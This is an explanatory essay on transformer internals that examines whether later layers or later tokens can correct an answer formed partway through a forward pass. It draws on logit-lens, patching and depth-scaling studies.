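# Why Transformers Resist Correction Partway Through a Computation

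## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the text so far passes through a fixed stack of layers, each of which adds its output to what the layers below it produced. This run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each possible next token. In the outer loop, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. Because both loops add new results to old ones, one might suspect that a transformer has trouble taking back an early mistake.

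In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, sentences to complete such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model correctly answered "Austin" for Dallas, but for Tampa it stopped halfway and answered "Florida". They used a tool that translates internal vectors into words to read the model's top word after each layer of the Dallas sentence, at the position where the answer is produced. The top word was "Washington" after layer 24, "Texas" after layer 25, "Dallas" from layer 26 to layer 30, and "Austin" from layer 31.

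The Dallas run went through several wrong words before reaching the right one near the top of the stack. In the Tampa run, only later layers could have corrected the error within the same forward pass. Once the pass is over, "Florida" is part of the text, and only more text can correct it. The model may continue with "whose capital is Tallahassee", or a user may object.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model holds one vector, a list of 2,560 numbers in the case of Gemma-3-4B. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer has two parts that add to it: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position alone. If $x_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, the update rule is

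$$x_\ell^{\text{mid}} = x_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{norm}(x_\ell)), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{norm}(x_\ell^{\text{mid}})).$$

Layer $\ell$ adds its attention output and its MLP output to the old state $x_\ell$ to produce the new state $x_{\ell+1}$. The sum of these two outputs is the layer update, $u_\ell = x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell$.

The function "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. In the pre-norm design, each part of a layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the unscaled original. The first transformers normalised after the addition, but almost all recent ones are pre-norm, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). A pre-norm stream can grow with depth, and as it does, an update of a given size changes it proportionally less.

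Because each layer adds its update to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and every layer's update. No layer can overwrite what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information, once added, stays until another layer deletes it by adding its negative. They saw hints that some components do this.

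The sum also tells us what turning an answer requires. The model's last step scores each token by multiplying the final vector with that token's own vector $w$ from the output matrix $W_U$. Suppose a wrong token $a$ leads the right token $b$ by $m_\ell = (w_a - w_b)\cdot x_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. With $L$ layers, numbered from 0, the lead at the end is

$$m_L = m_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} (w_a - w_b)\cdot u_k .$$

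The final normalisation scales both scores equally, once its fixed weights are folded into $w$, so it cannot change which token leads. The answer changes if the later updates together reduce $a$'s lead by more than $m_\ell$. A correction has to outweigh the lead because it cannot erase it. The rule allows this, but the size and direction of the later updates depend on the trained weights.

### Attention, the causal mask and the two axes of correction

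For attention, each layer computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) roughly explains the query as the information a token needs, the key as what it offers and the value as the content it contributes. The layer compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, converts the matches into weights and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values.

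A causal mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change as the text grows, and software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. With attention in both directions, every new token would change all the keys and values and make the stored ones useless, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out. The drawback of the causal mask is that the stored vectors at "Florida" stay the same even if the model writes "no, Tallahassee" immediately afterwards. Later tokens can give "Florida" less weight or add information that counts against it.

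Zahedi and colleagues lay out the whole computation as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Editing a cell can change only the cells above it and to its right. Correction can therefore happen along two axes. The upward axis is depth, which covers the remaining layers at the same position within one forward pass. The rightward axis is time, which covers later tokens, each with its own forward pass.

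A correction in depth leaves no trace in the text and must be finished before the last layer. A correction in time can continue for as long as the text does, but the mistake stays in the text, where every later token can attend to it. Models do sometimes make corrections in time. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that all the models tested had some ability to recover from errors planted in their reasoning, including models not advertised as trained for it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that off-topic text in the context was enough to make a model break off and restart its answer. How strongly earlier tokens constrain later ones is a separate question.

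### Reading the stream and changing it

The most common reading tool is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced. It applies the model's final step to an intermediate vector:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = \text{norm}(x_\ell)\,W_U .$$

The result is the score each token would get if all later updates were zero. On GPT-2, the early predictions were mostly wrong but sensible, and the predictions often came close to the final distribution well before the last layer.

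The formula assumes that a half-finished vector is already in the format the last step expects, and often it isn't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer so that the reading matches the final output as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens, which produced the Dallas readings above, instead uses the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on the output. The layer at which an answer first appears can depend on the lens, so a claim that a model "decides at layer 22" may describe the lens rather than the model. In the American questions that Gemma answered correctly, the Jacobian lens, read at the city's own token, had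 the name of the state among its top five words from about layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22.

Two other reading tools need training. A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict one chosen property from the activations (the model's internal vectors). A sparse autoencoder finds sparse features without needing labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation $c$ as a short weighted sum of them plus an error term $e$, $c = e + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i v_i$. The number of active directions $k$ is usually below 500, and many of the directions $v_i$ have a meaning that people can name.

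None of this shows that the model uses what the tool reads. Showing that requires changing the vector and seeing what happens to the output. Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the vector from the same place in a run on another input. Activation steering adds a chosen vector while the model runs, $x_\ell \to x_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

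Patching also shows that an edit can fail because of where it is made. Zahedi and colleagues took the vector at the city token from a run about Oakland and copied it into the Dallas run. This changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the vector at the last token instead had no effect until layer 25, when it began to work, because attention had already moved the information there. An experimenter who edited only the city token, and only in late layers, would see no change in the answer and might call it resistance, even though that position had merely stopped affecting the answer.

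### Settling, inertia and active restoration

A wrong answer that ranks first at layer 20 may still rank first at the final layer for different reasons, and words like "commitment" and "decision" tend to make those reasons hard to tell apart.

Settling means only that the answer stops changing. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the top token as settled at layer $\ell$ if it stays on top in every layer after $\ell$. Observing this requires a lens and an undisturbed run. But an undisturbed run can't show how the later layers would have responded to a reason to change the answer, because they may have had none. Lock-in is the stronger claim that an early answer persists even when later layers or later text carry good evidence against it, so a test of lock-in has to supply that evidence.

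In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make a stronger claim with weaker evidence. They used the logit lens to track how four models ranked the answer letters of multiple-choice questions from layer to layer, and found a layer at which the eventual answer jumps up the ranking. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 on all four benchmarks, and on one of them the accuracy of the readings rose from 26% to 87% at that layer. They describe this as the point where the model commits. But they did not disturb the runs after that layer, so the readings show only that the answers settle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answers had not even fully settled. Its accuracy on the QASC benchmark was 59% just after the jump at layer 18 and 74% at the output, so at least 15 of the 100 answers changed after the "hard decision".

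Late layers do change answers in other settings. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a 28-layer model was told not to use a certain word. When it obeyed, the word's probability under the logit lens still rose until about layer 25, then fell. When it used the word anyway, the probability kept rising.

Inertia means that later updates are too small to change the answer. In the equation for the lead, they push against $a$, but by less than $m_\ell$. An experiment would show inertia if it found late updates that point towards the right answer but fall short, and if scaling those updates up flipped the answer.

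The size of a layer's update is weak evidence of how much the layer matters. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between the vectors of neighbouring late layers, and labels these layers idle. But a cosine of 0.95 implies an update at least 31% as long as the vector it modifies, and much smaller changes can matter if they are in the right direction. Zahedi and colleagues edited the vector at the country's own token in layer 20 to replace one country with another. The edit moved the vector by a few percent of its length at most, and Gemma named the new country's capital in 73% of cases. Random edits of the same size never had this effect.

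Active restoration means that later layers push a changed state back. Detecting it requires disturbing a run. The experimenter adds a disturbance $\delta$ at some layer and tracks the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams. Because the stream carries everything forward, the difference would stay exactly $\delta$ if the later layers made the same updates in both runs. If the difference shrinks in absolute length, the later layers have opposed it, and the result is called absorption. A difference that shrinks only relative to a growing stream is a case of inertia.

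*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports absorption of this kind in factual recall. Disturbances below a certain size shrank within one or two layers, by 81% in Llama 3.2 1B and 92% in Gemma 2 2B. This absorption need not depend on whether the disturbance was an error or a correction.

### What the architecture forces and what training produces

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each layer can only add to the residual stream, and a stored key can't reflect later tokens. These limits come from the architecture, so training can't remove them. Whether late updates are small, or oppose a disturbance, depends on the weights.

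One way to tell these apart is to look at a model before any training. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens settle in order, the first before the second and so on, up to the fourth token even in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. Ordered settling therefore needs no learning, which is one more reason not to interpret it as a decision, since a network with random weights has no basis for one.

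In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the layer just before it added. Saved copies of the open model OLMo 7B from different stages of training show that training produces this pattern. It was missing 5% of the way through training, visible at 21% and stronger after that. But GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect a difference in their design, so the pattern may depend on architecture even though it is learned.

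Fine-tuning is a poor substitute for either test. Aravindan and Kejriwal call their layer architectural partly because it stayed in the same place when they fine-tuned two of the models. They trained for a single pass over 8,000 to 10,000 examples, using a method that adds a small correction to the existing weights. A pattern learned in the original training could easily survive this fine-tuning too.

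The most direct test is to change the design, retrain the model and see whether the resistance changes. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) describes a model that keeps updating the keys of earlier tokens with information from later ones. Another design changes what each layer can read. An ordinary layer reads only the running sum of the preceding layers' outputs, but in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, each layer can read all of those outputs directly, as erogol explains in a newsletter on the Kimi K3 paper. If the resistance came from the running sum, it should be weaker in a model like this.

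## Why later layers change the residual stream less

In an untrained pre-norm model, late layers add updates about as large as those of early layers, but the residual stream has grown by then, so each update changes it proportionally less. This is the simplest argument for inertia, and most of it can be worked out on paper.

### How updates lengthen and turn the stream

Adding an update $u$ to a state $x$ changes the squared length as follows:

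$$\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u .$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to $x$, the last term is zero and the squared lengths add. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) consider the case where the initial vector has length 1 and every layer adds a perpendicular update of length 1. After $\ell$ layers the stream has length $\sqrt{1+\ell}$, which is 9 after 80 layers. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) get nearly the same result for random updates, which are perpendicular only on average. They conclude that a layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what $L$ earlier layers wrote.

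Real updates are not random, and their direction affects how fast the residual stream grows. Updates that point partly along the stream make it grow faster, while those that point against it slow its growth or shrink it. Figliolia and Millidge think successive updates are unlikely to consistently point against the stream in a space with so many dimensions. Training can still produce some opposition, and Patrawala and colleagues found models in which each layer cancels part of the previous layer's output.

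Normalisation removes the stream's length before a layer reads it, so the next layer can only respond to a change of direction. A perpendicular update turns the stream by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\|u\|}{\|x\|} .$$

With unit updates, the first layer turns the stream by 45 degrees and the 80th by about 6. The turns from 80 layers add up to only a little over twice the total from 20 layers.

### Why a small turn can still change the answer

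Suppose the residual stream has length 100 when a late layer adds a perpendicular update of length 5. The stream turns by $\arctan(0.05)$, or about 3 degrees. Turning it by 45 degrees would take a perpendicular update of length 100, or twenty updates of length 5 that all point the same way. So if a model misreads a sentence early on and much of the stream comes to reflect the wrong reading, one late layer can't replace everything that reflects it with an update of ordinary size.

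A much smaller update can be enough to change the answer. Which of two tokens leads depends only on the state's position along one direction, $w_a - w_b$ in the equation for the lead. Suppose the same state of length 100 favours answer A over answer B by 3 units along that direction. An update of 4 units in the opposite direction puts B ahead by 1 unit but turns the stream by only 2.3 degrees. That is a smaller turn than in the first example, where the answer need not have changed.

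The update still has to point in the right direction. In a stream of 2,560 numbers, like Gemma-3-4B's, a random update of length 4 would typically move the state only about 0.08 units along this line. This fits the country experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, where small edits worked only if they were not random.

Growth therefore makes a broad revision harder, but it does not by itself fix the answer. Whether a later update can overturn A depends on A's lead. If forty layers have each added half a unit in A's favour, the lead is 20 units, and no update of length 5 can overturn it. If those layers added unrelated information instead, the stream may be just as long but the lead only 3 units.

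Broad changes also happen fairly late in ordinary runs. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sequences in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. In the early layers, the vector at each position decoded to the input token at that position. The switch to the next token, the one the model has to predict, came at around layer 17. Lys and colleagues describe the residual connection as a conservative bias because it carries the input token forward. The later layers of the trained model generally overcame that bias.

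### Layer contributions in Llama 3.1 70B

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer contributes in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer open model from Meta, as it processed ten grade-school maths problems. They divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and stayed low until it rose again in the last few layers.

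Growth in the stream's norm does not by itself predict the sharp drop or the rise at the end. With unit updates, the ratio would fall gradually from 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50, and it would be lowest at the last layer. So the derivation explains why late updates tend to be relatively small, but the shape of the curve has to come from what the layers learned. The rise at the end also means that layers can write relatively large updates even where the stream's norm is largest.

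Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each update with that of the stream. After the first few layers, most updates in the first half pointed partly against the stream, which they interpret as erasing. From around the middle, updates pointed partly along the stream. Such updates lengthen the stream more than perpendicular ones and turn it less. But the comparison uses whole vectors, and an update can point along the stream overall while opposing it on the one line that separates A from B. The result therefore doesn't show that late layers strengthen whatever answer is already there.

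To find out what the late updates do, the researchers skipped one layer at a time, passing the stream on unchanged, and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet skipping a late layer affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. In a variant, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top.

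Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers builds up intermediate results and the second half refines the probabilities for the next token, with each layer working mostly independently of the others. This independence follows partly from the small size of the updates. If an update turns the stream by 3 degrees, skipping it changes the direction that the next layer reads by only 3 degrees, so that layer has little to react to. These small updates still matter for the prediction, as the second worked example would lead one to expect.

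For corrections within a forward pass, the late layers' independence from each other may matter more than the size of their changes to the residual stream. A single late layer can counteract a wrong answer alone. But a two-step correction, where one late layer detects a conflict and a later one acts on it, requires late layers to build on each other's output, which they seem to do little in Llama.

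In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which are also pre-norm, the relative contribution of later layers was steadier than in Llama. Qwen 3 32B used all of its layers, and its late layers mattered more than its early ones. The pre-norm design therefore does not force late layers to weaken as much in every model as they do in Llama.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, nevertheless blame pre-norm for the "curse of depth", their term for deep layers contributing much less than early ones. They removed layers one at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing an early layer lowered the score severely, but removing any one of many layers beyond the 18th barely changed it.

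Their explanation starts with an earlier layer adding a small change $\delta$ to the stream. Because the next layer only adds to the stream, it passes $\delta$ on unchanged and adds its own response to $\delta$. Normalisation divides the stream by its length before the layer reads it, so in a stream ten times as long, the same $\delta$ produces a response about a tenth as large. In a very long stream the response almost disappears, and the layer comes close to an identity map, whose output equals its input.

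An identity map would carry a wrong answer to the final layer unchanged, and it would do the same with a correction that an experimenter added halfway through. This is pure inertia, and it can't explain absorption, in which later layers shrink the added change.

How close real layers come to this depends on how fast the stream grows. Sun and colleagues show that the stream's variance, which is roughly its squared length divided by the number of entries, grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, their theorem implies that very deep layers become nearly identity maps, but it doesn't imply this for slower growth. The proof also assumes that weights and activations are random and independent, which isn't true of trained models. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theoretical analysis of how signals spread through transformers, finds linear growth,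 with each layer adding about the same amount of variance.

Training can make the residual stream grow much more. In a 130-million-parameter model, Sun and colleagues found that the variance in the deep layers rose after about 2,000 training steps, reaching 175 in the last layer. Starting with smaller weights did not prevent this.

Their best evidence comes from two models of that size, which they trained to differ only in where the normalisation sat. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, which normalises the stream after each addition, the deep layers were essential and the early ones expendable. So the position of the normalisation influences which layers end up weak, at least in small models, but post-norm only moved the weakness from the deep layers to the early ones.

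### Why training does not make up for the growth

The update rule allows late layers to write longer updates. If the residual stream has grown to nine times its starting length, training could make the late layers' outputs nine times as large, and they would still turn the stream as much as early layers do.

Figliolia and Millidge argue that weight decay discourages layers from producing larger outputs. Weight decay is a standard part of training that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. Because the input to a layer always has the same size, the layer needs larger weights to produce a larger output, and weight decay penalises large weights. Csordás and colleagues made the same argument more briefly a year earlier.

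A second obstacle in their account, separate from weight decay, is that the stream can be longer at one token than at another, and normalisation removes this difference from the layer's input. An update of length 10 turns a stream of length 50 by 11 degrees and a stream of length 200 by 3. A layer can learn an output size that suits the average token, but it can't adjust that size to the stream's length at each token.

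The weight-decay argument is less secure than the second obstacle, which follows directly from the design. Franke and colleagues note that the learned scaling factors in each normalisation step can get around the penalty on weights by enlarging a layer's input and so its output. They think late layers in ordinary models produce large outputs this way. Llama 3.1 70B also makes large updates in its last layers, so the penalty, if Meta used one, did not prevent them.

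If weight decay were the main reason for weak late layers, more of it should weaken them further. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, found instead that stronger weight decay went together with a smaller variance and better use of the layers. This may be because weight decay also restrains the early layers, so the residual stream has a smaller norm when it reaches the late layers and they can change its direction more easily. Weight decay may still weaken late layers directly, but its net effect seems to be to strengthen their influence.

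### Whether late layers have anything left to do

Later layers might also make small updates because the answer is already good by the middle of the stack, and large changes would only make it worse. If so, the small updates wouldn't be evidence for or against resistance to correction.

If later layers change the residual stream less because the computation is already finished, they should change it more on harder questions. Csordás and colleagues tested this with maths problems of graded difficulty and with questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps. They calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers that affected later tokens, weighted by the size of the effect. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found no increase on harder tasks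 in the Qwen-2.5 family. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their layers than their base models did.

Both studies averaged over many tokens of the answer, and most of those tokens may be easy even when the question is hard. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using stories about family relations that took 2 to 10 steps to work out and had a one-word answer, such as "grandson". In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, readings of the correct answer began to improve several layers earlier for stories with few steps than for those with many. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. So in some models, later layers probably change the residual stream less partly because the work is already finished, though the evidence is limited.

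Late layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On the 10-step stories, the model Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% of the answers right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on. Even so, the late layers were still strong enough to replace an answer.

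A more direct test is to make the late layers do more and see whether the model improves. If nothing is left for them to do, it shouldn't. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. One had all its layers from the start. Others began with four and gained four more at each stage, copied from the middle of the stack. All the models had the same final architecture, training data and weight decay.

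The conventionally trained model reached its final accuracy on a simple variable-assignment task by layer 18. In the models that had gained layers during training, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, and skipping late layers hurt performance more. These models were also better at reasoning. The best of them scored 18.6% on maths word problems and 47% on a set of small reasoning tasks, while the conventional model scored 13.8% and 35%. This suggests that late layers can do useful work that the conventional model's did not. However, both models had the same average error in predicting ordinary text, to two decimal places. The conventional model's late layers may therefore have had little to add on most text, which would also explain why ordinary training did not lead them to compute more.

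This result also counts against the growth explanation, because the better models had the same pre-norm design. Kapl and colleagues also tested the rescaling that Sun and colleagues had proposed to curb the growth. In Sun's experiments, it had lowered the prediction error and made removing deep layers more damaging. In Kapl's, it made the model rely less on its late layers, and at 1.7 billion parameters it did not reduce the prediction error. Curbing the growth was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong late layers.

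Training from scratch on a narrower task can also change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained standard transformers with 244 million parameters only on arithmetic problems, and these models used more layers for the later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, without the question text. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of problems, it mostly kept its original pattern of layer use.

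The growth of the residual stream seems to matter more in deeper models. Figliolia and Millidge compared ordinary models of 18 to 40 layers with versions whose updates turn the stream by an amount that doesn't depend on its length, keeping the number of parameters fixed. In the ordinary models, each added layer turned the stream less, as the square-root rule predicts. In the modified versions, the total turn grew about linearly with depth, and their advantage in prediction error was largest in the deepest models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tests another modified design, reports that ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while the modified models kept improving. These results can't be explained by later layers having nothing left to do, because in both experiments there was still error to remove.

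These experiments suggest that growth makes weak late layers likely, especially in very deep models, and that training determines how weak they become. The Kapl experiment is the strongest evidence for the role of training, because it changed how the late layers worked without changing the architecture.

Late layers may also all do much the same work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the error of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their depth. The proposed reason is that many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, rather than building on each other's results. This would explain why late layers in Llama matter for the prediction but hardly affect one another. It would also explain a finding by Muhtar and colleagues, who trained models with 12 to 32 layers. They counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its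 best linear approximation raised the model's error by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 75% in the shallowest model to 53% in the deepest, yet the deepest model predicted text best.

If late layers mostly average, they can correct errors that differ from layer to layer, but not an error they all share. For example, if an early layer has written "Florida" into the stream where "Tallahassee" should be, all the later layers read the same wrong word, and adding more layers would not help.

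## At which layer the predicted answer settles

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens, the trained variant of the logit lens, to list the top tokens after each layer of Llama 3 8B as it labeled a sentence "positive" or "negative". The top token was a line break from layer 7 to layer 14. "Love" and then "neutral" appeared in second place around layers 17 and 18. "Positive" moved into first place at layer 19 and was still there at layer 29.

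The predictions read from successive layers start with filler, move on to words related to the task, and end with one of the permitted answers. If early answers were generally hard to reverse, the first readable prediction should usually match the final output.

### How long the first guess lasts

The top token usually changes after the early layers. Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the top token after every layer in four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, although those ten make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. They suggest that the first layers have gathered little from the context, so a common word like "the" is the best guess. Later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top tokens. When the first layer's top token was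 a rare word, they replaced it almost every time.

This is direct evidence against the model locking in its first guess. It is weaker evidence about answers that emerge in the middle layers, because the early guesses have almost no support. Replacing "the" with a word that fits the sentence doesn't require the model to reverse a well-supported answer.

The depth at which the right word appears also depends on the word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, articles first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text, as "York" is after "New".

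On tasks with a fixed set of answers, Gupta and colleagues found that the first half of the layers brought the permitted answers into the top ranks, and the second half chose among them. On MMLU questions, Pythia's top letter kept switching from layer to layer, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer, whatever the right answer was.

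They checked the two phases by copying the vector at the answer position in a sentiment run into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched layers after the transition between the phases, it answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". The imposed answer persisted even though later layers could still attend to the question and its four options, which were good evidence against it. This experiment comes closer to testing lock-in than observing an undisturbed run does. But it concerns the kind of answer the model gives, and the choice between A and B may be easier to reverse.

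### The jump in multiple-choice accuracy

Aravindan and Kejriwal place that choice at a single layer. For each layer they averaged the rank of the eventual answer among the four options, over 100 questions per benchmark. Their "hard decision layer" is the one where this average rank improves most over the layer before. (The formula printed in the paper has its sign reversed and would pick the layer where the rank worsens most.) Guessing would get 25% right. These are some of the accuracies they read off with the logit lens:

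| Model and benchmark | Layer of the jump | Before the jump | After the jump | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, QASC | 25 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASC | 18 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

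Every model has such a layer by definition, because an average rank that improves must improve most at some layer. The jump can also be very large and tends to recur at the same layer, which the definition does not guarantee. Both patterns are strongest in Qwen. Its eventual answer had an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09 right after the jump, so little changed afterwards.

Llama fits the description much less well. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its eventual answer ranked 1.97 on average at the hard decision layer, so at least 33 of the 100 eventual answers still ranked below another option. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the jump came five layers later than on the other benchmarks. Accuracy then fell by nine points, so at least nine questions had the right answer ranked first just after the jump but a wrong one at the output.

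Letters are also a questionable measure of when a model has chosen an answer. When Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options in the same QASC questions with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was 57% after the jump and 77% at the output. The layers after the jump therefore added 20 points, compared with only two when the options had ordinary letters. Layer 25 may be where Qwen attaches a familiar label to an option it has already chosen. If so, near-chance accuracy before the jump shows only that the letter was not yet readable.

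In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) used neither multiple-choice questions nor the logit lens. He asked four models 2,256 factual questions whose answers recur, such as a person's country of citizenship, and averaged the internal states of all training questions that received the same answer. An answer counted as readable at a layer if the state for a new question was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In every model, the share of readable answers jumped at one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way up. The jump is therefore not just an artifact of the logit lens or multiple-choice questions. But the states for each answer kept drawing closer together for about ten more layers.

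The single layer reported for each model may still partly result from averaging over questions. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) presents a method for classifying clinical texts. The method identifies the first layer at which the uncertainty between two answers drops sharply, and this layer varies from document to document.

### How close a settled answer is to flipping

An answer can lead for many layers by a very small margin. The first version of *The Shape of Wisdom*, which Rana posted in May 2026, was a different study that measured this margin. It followed 3,000 MMLU questions through each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded three quantities at every layer. The state is the answer's margin, a lead in score like the $m_\ell$ in the equation for the lead. The motion is the change in that margin at the next layer. The boundary is the distance from a flip, which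 is the size of the margin. An answer that leads by 2 and loses 0.5 per layer would reach the point of flipping after four more layers.

The accompanying code, by gut-puncture, checks stability over the last eight layers and requires a margin of at least 0.3. That is a low bar, since a margin of 0.3 makes one option only about 1.35 times as likely as the other. Even so, the largest group of answers was correct but unstable.

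The size of that group overstates how fragile the final answers are, because an answer that arrives seven layers before the end counts as unstable even if it then leads by a wide margin. But the result shows that many correct answers were still undecided, or only just ahead, fairly late in the stack.

The margin at the output is a better guide to fragility. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly. In a random pair of one question the model then got wrong and one it still got right, the first had the smaller original margin about 87% of the time. A prediction from the middle of the network, which multiplied the change in the internal state there by the slope of the margin, ranked such pairs correctly only 68% of the time and almost never predicted that an answer would flip. Combining the original margin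 with the size of the change in the middle and its growth from there to the end raised the figure from 87% to 91%. How close an answer is to flipping therefore depends partly on what the later layers do with a change.

A push in the right direction can also change a settled answer late in the network. In the revised study, Rana took questions the model had answered wrongly and moved its internal state to the average state for the right answer. Late in the network, this produced the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for random moves of the same size. Before the jump in readability, the targeted moves almost never worked. The answers were therefore easiest to change after they had become readable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the jump made them irreversible. The early moves probably failed because attention had not yet brought the answer to that position,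 as with the early patches at the last token in Gemma.

### Middle layers can be better or worse than the output

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt placed worked examples with wrong answers before a question. As Belrose and colleagues recount, answers read from earlier layers with the logit lens were often less affected by the false examples than the final output was. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens works badly. On a task about how two sentences relate, accuracy with false examples peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output.

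People often cite this finding, correctly, as a case of late layers spoiling a good answer, but it is also evidence against lock-in. The model had a fairly good early answer, and its later layers revised that answer in response to contrary evidence in the text. Although the evidence was false, a model that could not revise its early answers would have kept the original one.

A more recent experiment found a similar pattern without any false examples. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. In Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned-lens readings from early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output was. The lens had been trained only to imitate the output, so it could not have supplied the better answer. The paper suggests that expectations from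 ordinary text, which don't suit the artificial process, take over in the later layers.

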